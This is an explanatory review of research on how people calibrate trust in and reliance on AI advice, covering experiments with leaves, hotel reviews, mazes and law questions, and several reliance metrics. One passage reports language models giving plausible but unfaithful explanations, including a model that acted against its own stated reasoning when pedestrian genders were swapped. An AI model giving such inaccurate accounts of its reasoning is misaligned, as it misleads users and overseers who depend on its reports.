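# Appropriate trust in AI explanations: how users calibrate their reliance on a model over time

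## What trust, reliance and explanation mean

An AI system that advises people is sometimes wrong. Designers often show an explanation next to the advice, hoping to help users notice the system's mistakes. Noticing them would help users develop appropriate trust, which is trust that matches how dependable the system is. Researchers study appropriate trust mostly by observing which advice people follow and which they reject.

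In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) put 300 people recruited online in roughly the position of a worker in a university's student support office. Each participant decided whether each of fifteen students was on track to graduate or needed extra support. For each student, they saw a table of grades, exams taken and passed, family background, tuition payments and debt, along with an AI system's prediction of whether the student would drop out. Some participants also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts that counted most towards the prediction and coloured them red or green in the table. The system was simulated, and the researchers had fixed its answers so that four of the fifteen predictions were wrong.

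Trust is the worker's attitude toward the system, usually measured with a questionnaire, while reliance is what the worker does with the prediction, which an observer can count. Later studies often return to Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act unless something like a shortage of time prevents it. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since operators who were sure of themselves and doubtful of the machine tended to keep manual control.

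People's trust in an adviser can differ from their reliance on the advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, concluded from a review of 22 studies that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

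Definitions of trust differ slightly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as involving a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which Lee and See would have classed as an intention, one step closer to action. On both accounts, reliance is the action.

Advice can be right or wrong, and the worker can follow or reject it, so each decision has four possible outcomes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) base their whole analysis on these outcomes in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

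| | The worker follows the prediction | The worker rejects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **The prediction is right** | Appropriate reliance; right decision | Underreliance; wrong decision |
| **The prediction is wrong** | Overreliance; wrong decision | Appropriate reliance; right decision |

Overreliance here might mean that a student heading for failure gets no help because the worker trusts the system's wrong prediction that the student will graduate. Underreliance can cause the same harm if the worker dismisses a correct warning.

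Rejecting a wrong prediction guarantees a right decision only because this task has two possible answers. Someone naming the species in a photograph can reject a wrong name and choose another wrong one. Experiments with many possible answers also have to look at error recovery, which means rejecting wrong advice and giving the correct answer.

Agreement is ambiguous as well. If the worker had already decided that the student would drop out, an observer can't learn anything about reliance from seeing the worker accept the same prediction. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and several scoring formulas use that first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues are wary of this set-up because many real decisions have no such first step, and people may cling to their first guess.

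### From autopilots to explainable AI

The idea of appropriate trust is older than explainable AI. Lee and See wrote about automation such as autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Earlier researchers had called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Lee and See traced both, in part, to a mismatch between people's trust and what the machine could do.

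They called the match between trust and the machine's capability "calibration". Too much trust for that capability leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. They thought trust should also have resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust. And it should have specificity, which means that people trust a particular function of the machine, or its state at a particular moment, instead of the machine as a whole. Their instruction to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They suggested that a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be the better choice if people could understand it well enough to judge it.

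Explainable AI, the field that builds explanations for the output of machine-learning models, adopted this goal. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, issued *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for research proposals on techniques that would let people understand, "appropriately trust" and manage AI systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe one intended user as an intelligence analyst who chooses which items to investigate from the recommendations of software that often raises false alarms. They wanted experiments with human users to measure appropriate trust as well as satisfaction, understanding of the system and task performance.

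This is a demanding test of an explanation. Analysts may find the explanations clear, like them, and accept more recommendations as a result, but their reliance becomes more appropriate only if most of the additional recommendations they accept are correct.

### Trusting a system and relying on one answer

A user can know exactly how accurate a system is overall and still be unable to judge whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice and the user knows it is right 80 times in 100. Following all the advice yields 80 right decisions. A more cautious user might follow 80 pieces of advice and reject 20, to match the system's accuracy. If this user cannot spot the errors, the rejected advice will on average include 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The user then makes 64 right decisions by following advice and 4 by rejecting it, or 68 in all, which is 12 fewer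 than by following everything.

With the same 80 acceptances and 20 rejections, the user could have scored anything from 60, if all the rejected advice was right, to 100, if it was all wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues work through this reasoning for a 70% case and then prove the general one. If *p* is the system's accuracy and *a* is the share of its advice that the user follows, a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong can expect to be right in a share *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) of the decisions. For any system better than a coin toss, this share is highest, at *p*, when the user follows all the advice. Knowing that the system is 80% accurate can help someone choose between always following it and ignoring it, but doesn't help them find the 20% of answers that are wrong.

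In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) distinguish raising trust from calibrating it, which is meant to help people recognize when the model is wrong. They cite an earlier experiment on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. Showing people the system's accuracy, or explanations of its answers, made them accept more advice and decide better, but it also made them more willing to accept wrong advice. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them accept more of its advice will improve their average accuracy.

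*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model for a yes-or-no task, such as credit scoring, that is right only half the time but is more likely to be right for some groups of cases than for others. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, the user can anticipate when the model will be right, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

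That assumes the system's errors follow patterns. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors are random, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to always follow the system if it does better than the person on average and never follow it if it does worse. Appropriate reliance on individual answers is possible only when the errors are systematic enough for a person to recognise.

Researchers do not always keep these terms separate. Schemmer and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2021 that define "appropriate trust" as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which describes appropriate reliance in individual cases. Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Someone who trusts every computer will be well calibrated to a good one, but will probably keep trusting it after an update makes it worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust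 in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) reserves the term "warranted trust" for trust caused by the system's own trustworthiness.

### Kinds of explanation

Some explanations cover a single answer rather than how the model works in general. For a photograph of an animal, the system can highlight the regions that most influenced its answer, often with a coloured overlay called a saliency map. If the colour covers the background instead of the animal, the user has some reason to doubt the answer. A system can also show similar cases with known answers and let the user judge how alike they are. An explanation by weighted factors lists the facts of the case and how much each contributed to the answer, much as the student support screen does. A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can write their own rationales, either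 as a trace of step-by-step reasoning or as a justification written after the answer.

Zhang and colleagues had a decent theoretical argument for weighted factors. They reasoned that when a model is unsure, perhaps no single factor stands out, which would warn the user. They tested this with people predicting from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the explanations had no perceivable effect on calibration. A confidence score, the model's estimate of its chance of being right, did help people see when to trust it. Six years later, Raees and Papangelis still list weighted factors and similar examples among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed.

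An explanation can also convince the reader without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the first quality plausibility and the second faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) explains that in LLMs, a convincing rationale can leave out the factors that mattered, and a faithful one can accompany a wrong answer. The convincing but unfaithful kind is more worrying for users who have only the explanation to judge by. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that simulated this situation with users who could not verify the solutions. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them accept more answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

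Such rationales can carry real information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well AI models could predict another model's behavior with and without that model's explanation of itself. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still badly misleading. One model explained its choice in a dilemma about swerving a vehicle, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians. Predicting what a model will do also differs from judging whether its answer is right. If a model reasons badly, a faithful explanation protects users only if they can see that the reasoning is bad.

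### What could make reliance appropriate

An explanation can produce appropriate reliance on its own only if users can see that it looks different when the advice is wrong. If it is equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong, it can only raise or lower users' acceptance of correct and incorrect advice together.

A user's own knowledge could make up for what an explanation lacks. A support worker who knows how a certain course is graded might recognise a bad prediction from the student's marks alone, with or without coloured highlights. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores improved people's calibration but not their final decisions, and suspected this was because the participants had too little knowledge that the model lacked. There is limited evidence on this question, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices.

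Experience with the system is the other candidate. Lee and See describe a loop in which trust and reliance affect each other. People who distrust a machine leave it off and so never see it succeed, while people who trust it a great deal check it less often and may miss its failures. People also trust a machine less if it was unreliable at first, even after it has improved. But they can also learn where a machine fails. In the studies Lee and See review, a small erratic fault damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

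In an advice task, that sort of learning usually requires being told the correct answer after a decision. Spillner and colleagues gave no such feedback, to avoid influencing trust, so their participants could reach the fifteenth student without finding out that the system had been wrong about any of the others.

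## Two experiments that made appropriate trust measurable

In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) gave people feedback after every decision to track how their trust changed as they learned about the system. They also defined a score for appropriate trust, which Schemmer and colleagues refined three years later. People classified leaves in the first experiment and judged hotel reviews in the second.

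### Identifying leaves

Yang and colleagues recruited 33 staff members of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US for two sessions of about an hour and a half. The participants acted as assistant botanists. On each trial they saw a leaf and a classifier's recommendation, such as hazel, and chose whether to follow it. The classifier covered ten species and was 71% accurate. Most people can't name a species from a single leaf, so the participants needed the help, but anyone can compare two leaves by eye. After each choice, they saw whether the classifier had been correct and whether their decision had been a good one.

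The explanations consisted of labelled leaves from the classifier's training data. An algorithm started at the leaf being classified and moved outwards through its nearest neighbours, by the classifier's measure of similarity, until it reached leaves of other species. Participants saw examples of the recommended species alongside the closest lookalikes from other species. If a lookalike resembled the leaf better than the examples did, the recommendation was probably wrong.

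Four of the eight conditions showed each leaf as a greyscale picture. The other four used a rose chart, a circular diagram whose petals represent the measurements the classifier used, such as how elongated the leaf is. Each set of four included a control condition without an explanation and three conditions with different explanation layouts: a grid with one column per species, a tree that linked the leaf to its neighbours step by step, and a network that showed more of the links. Every participant completed 27 scored trials in each condition, and the classifier was right on 20 of the 27.

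The appropriate trust score was the share of the 27 decisions in which the participant followed a correct recommendation or rejected an incorrect one, so it measured appropriate reliance. Yang and colleagues defined overtrust as the share of trials on which people followed an incorrect recommendation, and undertrust as the share on which they rejected a correct one. Someone who followed every recommendation would score 74%, with 26% overtrust and no undertrust. The score did not include error recovery, which later experiments with puzzles measured.

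Every explanation raised appropriate trust and lowered overtrust compared with no explanation. The researchers report these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Typical values were 0.84 for the rise in appropriate trust and 1.01 for the fall in overtrust. Pictures outperformed charts by a much larger margin, with a *d* of 1.90 for appropriate trust. Pictures also reduced undertrust, but the evidence for charts was inconclusive. The layouts mattered much less. With the best explanations, participants almost always made good decisions.

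*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020), which shares a co-author with the leaf study, reports that the study's participants did about as well as the classifier alone when they had no explanation, and interprets this as a sign of overtrust. With labelled pictures to compare, participants came close to a perfect score, even though they couldn't name the species themselves and the classifier was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

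It is less clear that the pictures explained the classifier. They may have worked more like a field guide, letting people check the name for themselves. Yang and colleagues point out that the pictures contained details beyond the classifier's own measurements, and that participants could not have understood how the classification worked. Being able to check the name may be all people need to decide whether to follow a recommendation. But we can't tell from this result whether an explanation would help when users can't check the answer by looking.

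### How trust moved, and where it went wrong

Participants also had a "trust meter", a slider from −100 (complete distrust) to +100 (complete trust), which they could move at any time. Yang and colleagues recorded whether it went up or down both before and after the feedback appeared.

Before feedback, people tended to raise the meter for correct recommendations and lower it for incorrect ones, somewhat more so when they had an explanation. With pictures, they appeared to lower it for incorrect recommendations at this stage, but with charts they hardly moved it until they got feedback. Feedback had a strong effect in every condition, and a stronger one with charts than with pictures, presumably because people using charts had more left to learn. After feedback, having an explanation made little further difference.

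For these results, the researchers kept only the direction of each movement within a trial and averaged it over the trials, so the analysis doesn't show whether anyone judged the twentieth leaf better than the fifth.

The charts were in one respect the more accurate explanation, because they showed the measurements the classifier used. But the researchers had left out what each petal meant, to avoid overwhelming people, and participants struggled to see why a difference in shape between two charts should matter. They followed some wrong recommendations and rejected some right ones, because an accurate explanation was little help when they couldn't read it.

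People also did not always notice that they were having trouble. Among the chart layouts, participants rated the grid easiest to understand, yet they made better decisions with the tree, whose links showed more about how the examples were related. According to the abstract, explanations that are hard to understand may cause inappropriate trust. The results support a milder claim, that charts left people with more misplaced trust than pictures did but less overtrust than no explanation.

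Later results on examples are mixed. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested examples in two tasks, predicting income and classifying biographies. Examples helped people accept more correct advice without doing worse on incorrect advice, and the person and AI together did better than either alone. Weighted factors did not have these benefits. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no improvement in reliance from examples, weighted factors or a combination of the two, compared with plain advice. The leaf task may have suited examples unusually well because its participants could judge most cases by eye.

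### Hotel reviews and two ratios

Yang and colleagues showed participants the classifier's recommendation without first asking for their own answer, so their score can't distinguish people the classifier misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues asked for an answer first and scored only the cases in which the advice disagreed with that answer and one of the two was right.

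Their first ratio, relative AI reliance, is the proportion of cases in which people switched to the advice when their initial answer was wrong and the advice was right. The second, relative self-reliance, is the proportion in which they kept their initial answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1. A person who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse, so scoring high on both requires telling right advice from wrong.

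To try out the ratios, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction. The AI was 86% accurate on reviews of this kind, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and they gave no feedback once the two practice reviews were over.

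| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative AI reliance** | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| **Accuracy before advice** | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| **Accuracy after advice** | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was just significant (*p* = 0.05), while the fall in relative self-reliance was not (*p* = 0.54). Accuracy after advice didn't differ significantly between the groups. But advice alone lowered people's accuracy by 1.6 points, while advice with highlighting raised it by 2.5, and the difference between these changes was significant.

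Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would also have caused a significant drop in self-reliance. This is plausible, but the sampling error is large enough that the measured fall of 2.4 points is compatible with no change at all or with a real fall of about ten points, which would cancel the gain. Asking people for a first answer may also have made them stick to it, as the researchers acknowledge, and this could explain why they switched so rarely.

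The highlighting had no effect on trust ratings. But participants who trusted the system more showed more relative AI reliance and less relative self-reliance, meaning they accepted more of its advice, both good and bad. The researchers suspect that the highlighting worked by teaching people something about fake reviews. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* with a 100-person experiment that linked learning to appropriate reliance.

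### A higher score with less self-reliance

An explanation can raise accuracy while making people worse at resisting wrong advice. Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 cases. Both are right in 60, both are wrong in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and only the person is right in the other 10. Alone, the person would score 70% and the AI 80%. Suppose also that the person never changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

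| Who was right at first | Cases | Right in the end, without an explanation | Right in the end, with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Neither** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only the AI** | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| **Only the person** | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | 100 | 78 | 80 |

The explanation raises relative AI reliance from 0.7 to 0.9 and accuracy from 78% to 80%, but it lowers relative self-reliance from 0.4 to 0.2. The person now defers to the AI in eight out of ten cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. Following the AI every time would also achieve 80% accuracy, so the person's own judgement adds nothing to the result.

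According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person must correctly keep their own answer more often than they wrongly refuse to switch to the AI's in order to do better than the AI alone. Without the explanation, the person correctly keeps their answer 4 times and wrongly refuses to switch 6 times, so they score two percentage points below the AI. With the explanation, they do each twice and tie with the AI. Perfect judgement would yield 90% accuracy, because in ten cases neither the person nor the AI starts with the right answer.

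Whether this explanation is an improvement depends on what the system is for. An employer who only counts correct decisions would prefer it for the extra two points. But if the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, as a doctor or a judge might be, the explanation weakens that safeguard. Schemmer and colleagues say that the right levels of the two ratios depend on the task, but for performance, they count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Neither version of the example meets this standard, and the participants who judged the hotel reviews didn't meet it either.

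### Should explanations aim at trust at all?

Davis and colleagues object to trust as a goal for explanations. They think trust should grow out of experience with a reliable, useful system. A designer who optimises an explanation for trust may skip that process and hide what the system can really do, which leaves users with more trust than they would have developed naturally. They compare this to "metric hacking", or improving a measurement without improving what it stands for.

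Davis and colleagues trace the habit to the early 2000s, when developers of recommendation software added explanations to persuade a sceptical public to accept it. DARPA's call for "appropriate trust" in 2016 changed the goal, but they think even that is too vague to measure well. They would study trust only over long periods of real use. For shorter experiments, they recommend giving people a task and comparing how well they do with and without an explanation accompanying the advice. The scores of the person alone and the machine alone provide context, since a machine that beats every combination should perhaps do the job by itself.

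This is an argument about research methods, and Davis and colleagues offer no experiment in which optimising for trust inflated it. The argument applies more to questionnaires than to the leaf study, which Davis and colleagues cite as a good example of their own approach. Yang and colleagues similarly note that they would have counted overtrust as a success if they had looked only for an increase in trust.

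Comparing task scores also can't show whether a person has started to defer to the machine more often when the person is right. In the 100-case example, the comparison would show a benefit of two points, and the machine's own score of 80% would show that the person was adding nothing. To detect the change in deference, a researcher has to count the two kinds of disagreement separately.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

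In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance fails to distinguish two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

The usual definition also judges each decision by its outcome. Suppose the advice has a 90% chance of being right and the user's own answer has a 50% chance. Taking the advice is sensible, but an experimenter would record overreliance the one time in ten that the advice is wrong. Guo and colleagues want a measure that reflects how much a mistake in reliance worsens results on average, so that choosing the worse of two nearly equal options counts for little.

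The first benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The second must follow the AI as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so. The difference between the two benchmark scores is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too much or too little. The difference between the second benchmark score and the real person's score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by failing to distinguish cases where the AI is more likely to be right from cases where the person is.

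The 100-case example illustrates this, assuming a perfect judge could tell who was right in every disagreement. Without the explanation, the person follows the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements. A perfect judge who followed it 20 times would pick the 20 cases in which it was right and score 90. The person scores 78, and all 12 lost points are discrimination loss, which comes from choosing the wrong cases. With the explanation, the person follows the AI 26 times and scores 80. A perfect judge who followed it 26 times would accept six wrong answers and score 84. Of the person's ten lost points, six therefore come from following the AI too often and four are discrimination loss.

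Most of the person's large apparent improvement at telling cases apart with the explanation is arithmetic, because someone who rarely rejects advice has few chances to reject correct advice. If the person had conceded 20 disagreements at random, the average score would have been 76.7, and with 26 it would have been 78.7. The actual scores are 1.3 points higher in both conditions, so anyone would get the whole two-point gain by following this AI more often.

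Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people law school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations added no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Lowering people's trust would therefore have helped little, and Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that show where the AI tends to succeed and where it tends to fail.

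Another of the three, by Lai and Tan (2019), used hotel reviews like those in the experiment on the two ratios. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. No explanation could therefore have produced much complementary performance.

### Limits set by how often people follow the AI

How often someone follows the AI also limits how accurate they can be. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no decisions, a perfect score requires following the advice exactly as often as it is right. They also find that if the AI's accuracy is *p*, a person who follows it in less than 2*p* − 1 of the cases will do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose which advice to follow. This minimum rises as the AI improves, from 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time to 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

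People can also reach the same accuracy by relying on an AI in very different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half its advice at random, which gives them 50% accuracy. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them follow 90%, including all the wrong advice, and they reject only correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would call the two explanations equally good.

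To separate such cases, they measure where a person's accuracy falls between the worst and the best possible for someone who follows the AI that often. The first explanation scores 1 on this scale and the second scores 0. In the 100-case example, the person rejects ten pieces of advice without the explanation and is right to do so in four cases, which gives a score of 0.4. With the explanation, the person rejects four and is right in two, which gives 0.5. By this measure reliance improved slightly, while relative self-reliance fell by half.

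### When the AI repeats what the user already knows

Lee and See argue that users should trust a system as much as its capability warrants. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this does not always lead to the largest number of correct decisions, because the best level of trust also depends on how much of the AI's evidence the user already has.

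Suppose a support worker is worried about a student's exam results, and an AI predicts that the student will drop out. If the prediction rests mostly on the same exam results, it adds little, but the worker may treat it as a second opinion and become too confident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses it in a similar model and also finds that a weak AI can harm decisions when its information overlaps enough with the person's.

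Kong and colleagues model the person's evidence and the AI's evidence as numbers, each positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap multiplies the AI's number by a weight β, adds the result to their own number, and decides by the sign of the total. At β = 1 the person gives the AI's evidence full weight, and at β = 0.5 half. The researchers call β trust, but it is closer to reliance because it describes what the person does with the advice.

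Their formula for accuracy gives the following results for a person who would be right 76% of the time alone.

| | AI alone | Together, full trust | Together, half trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI has half as much evidence as the person, 90% of it shared** | 69.1% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| **AI has one and a half times as much evidence, 50% of it shared** | 80.7% | 81.2% | 80.2% |

In the first row, the person does slightly worse with the AI than alone, and trusting it less reduces the loss. In the second, the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone with full trust, but worse with half trust. The differences are small but go in opposite directions, so no single level of trust is best for both rows. For someone who neglects overlap, the harmful region exists only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly and gave the AI full weight would never do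 worse with it than alone.

Kong and colleagues then estimated trust and overlap from 2,199 answers given by 315 people in ChatBench, a set of experiments in which participants recruited online answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help, yet people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it should have had under the researchers' model.

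The AI was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both now several generations old. People using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. The researchers simulated a rule that settled each disagreement between a person and the AI by choosing the answer more likely to be right, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The participants had read Llama's answers, and the researchers think they could often tell when its reasoning was poor, which the rule could not do.

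The Llama result is a reason not to correct trust by formula when people can judge the content of the advice. But these data don't test the claim that low trust can protect people, because the estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and at the measured level of trust the harmful region would begin at about 0.86. The data also ruled out the extreme case in which people ignore overlap completely. It is still unknown whether professionals who look at the same scan or file as their AI come closer to the harmful region.

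### How far researchers agree on a measure

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis found limited consensus on how to measure reliance. Ten of the 22 studies score it much as the leaf study did, by whether people end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the person and the AI disagree. The remaining two measure whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

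If the person and the AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the first approach counts the case as overreliance and the second excludes it. In the 100-case example, the AI gives wrong advice 20 times. The first approach counts 16 of those cases (80%) as overreliance without an explanation and 18 (90%) with one. Under the second approach, people follow the wrong advice in 60% of the included cases without an explanation and 80% with one. Someone comparing two published rates of overreliance therefore needs to know which cases each study included.

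The studies are more consistent in procedure. In 20 of the 22, participants give an answer before they see the advice in at least some experiments, and Raees and Papangelis describe this as the standard design in recent work. Final accuracy is still the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Thirteen report overreliance and only eight report underreliance, so a study can easily show that an explanation made people more sceptical of wrong advice without showing how much correct advice they rejected. Most studies also score each interaction separately, and few track how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system.

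## Mazes, visual puzzles and logic questions: when people can check an explanation

The law school experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed was one of three in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). On the whole, people who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. Two later papers investigate when explanations can help people tell right advice from wrong. One examines the effort needed to check the advice, and the other examines whether the explanation makes checking possible.

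### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

In most earlier experiments, such as Lai and Tan's with hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the people it advised that they would have done best by always following its advice. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants classified 50 reviews, either all of beer or all of books, as positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 law school admission questions with an AI that was right on 65%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each condition passed a screening test and finished.

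Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the law school questions, it was a short argument. The researchers wrote these arguments themselves, using a test-preparation book, because they found no software that could write them well. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right.

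People and the AI together did better than either alone in every condition. On beer reviews, people scored 82% by themselves and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly raise accuracy on any of the three tasks.

That flat result combined two opposite effects. When the explanation covered only the AI's chosen answer, people judging beer reviews or answering law school questions did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. For book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead improved accuracy by 5% where the AI was wrong. Most people could correctly judge the reviews the AI got wrong without its help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes.

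The researchers also tried two remedies. The first showed the case for the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve. They still had to find the right answer when they doubted the AI's, and to notice the mistakes it made with high confidence. The second remedy replaced the computer's highlights with phrases that a person had picked. On beer reviews, 53% of participants rated these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the computer's, but again accuracy did not significantly improve.

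Few participants said they had used the explanations to check the AI's answers, and on the law school questions only 2% said so. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking took more effort on those questions.

The problem also occurs when people can adjust an AI's answer rather than only accept or reject it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs and an AI's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants could move as far from a score as they liked. They moved away from the low scores, but those who saw explanations moved less. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. The researchers had predicted the reverse, reasoning that an explanation would help people notice the mismatch between a good CV and a poor score.

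### The effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think that people choose, perhaps without noticing, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. This is a less pessimistic view than that people are bad at resisting anything that sounds like a reason. The researchers think earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not make checking any easier. For instance, reading an argument about a law school question can take as much thought as answering the question.

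They used mazes to vary the effort. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit, and it was right on 80% of the mazes, roughly as often as people were on their own in pilot tests. Its explanation was the path it had supposedly taken. When the AI was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

The following inequality illustrates the argument, though Vasconcelos and colleagues did not fit such a formula to their data. Checking pays when

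(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals it) × (value of avoiding the error) > effort of checking.

The AI's 20% error rate and the table's two bonuses for a correct maze, 50 cents and 1 cent, come from the experiments. The other numbers are invented, and they express effort as the smallest payment that would make it worthwhile.

| How the person checks | Chance that checking reveals an error | Bonus | Expected gain | Effort | Worth checking? |
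|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solves the maze without an explanation** | 80% | 50¢ | 8¢ | 12¢ | No |
| **Follows a path drawn on the maze** | 95% | 50¢ | 9.5¢ | 3¢ | Yes |
| **Follows a path written out in words** | 80% | 50¢ | 8¢ | 11¢ | No |
| **Follows a drawn path for a tiny bonus** | 95% | 1¢ | 0.19¢ | 3¢ | No |
| **Reads reasons that would sound just as good if the answer were wrong** | 5% | 50¢ | 0.5¢ | 3¢ | No |

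An explanation can therefore help by making errors easier to see or by reducing the effort needed to look for them. The drawn path does both. The last row describes an explanation that is quick to read but reveals almost nothing, so a sensible person wouldn't bother to study it closely.

The table assumes that someone who spots a wrong exit then finds the right one. If they instead guess among the other three, spotting the error is worth only a third as much, and the gain from following the drawn path falls to 3.2 cents, which barely outweighs the effort. This is why recovering from an error is harder than rejecting bad advice. The inequality also leaves out false alarms, where a check leads someone to reject correct advice.

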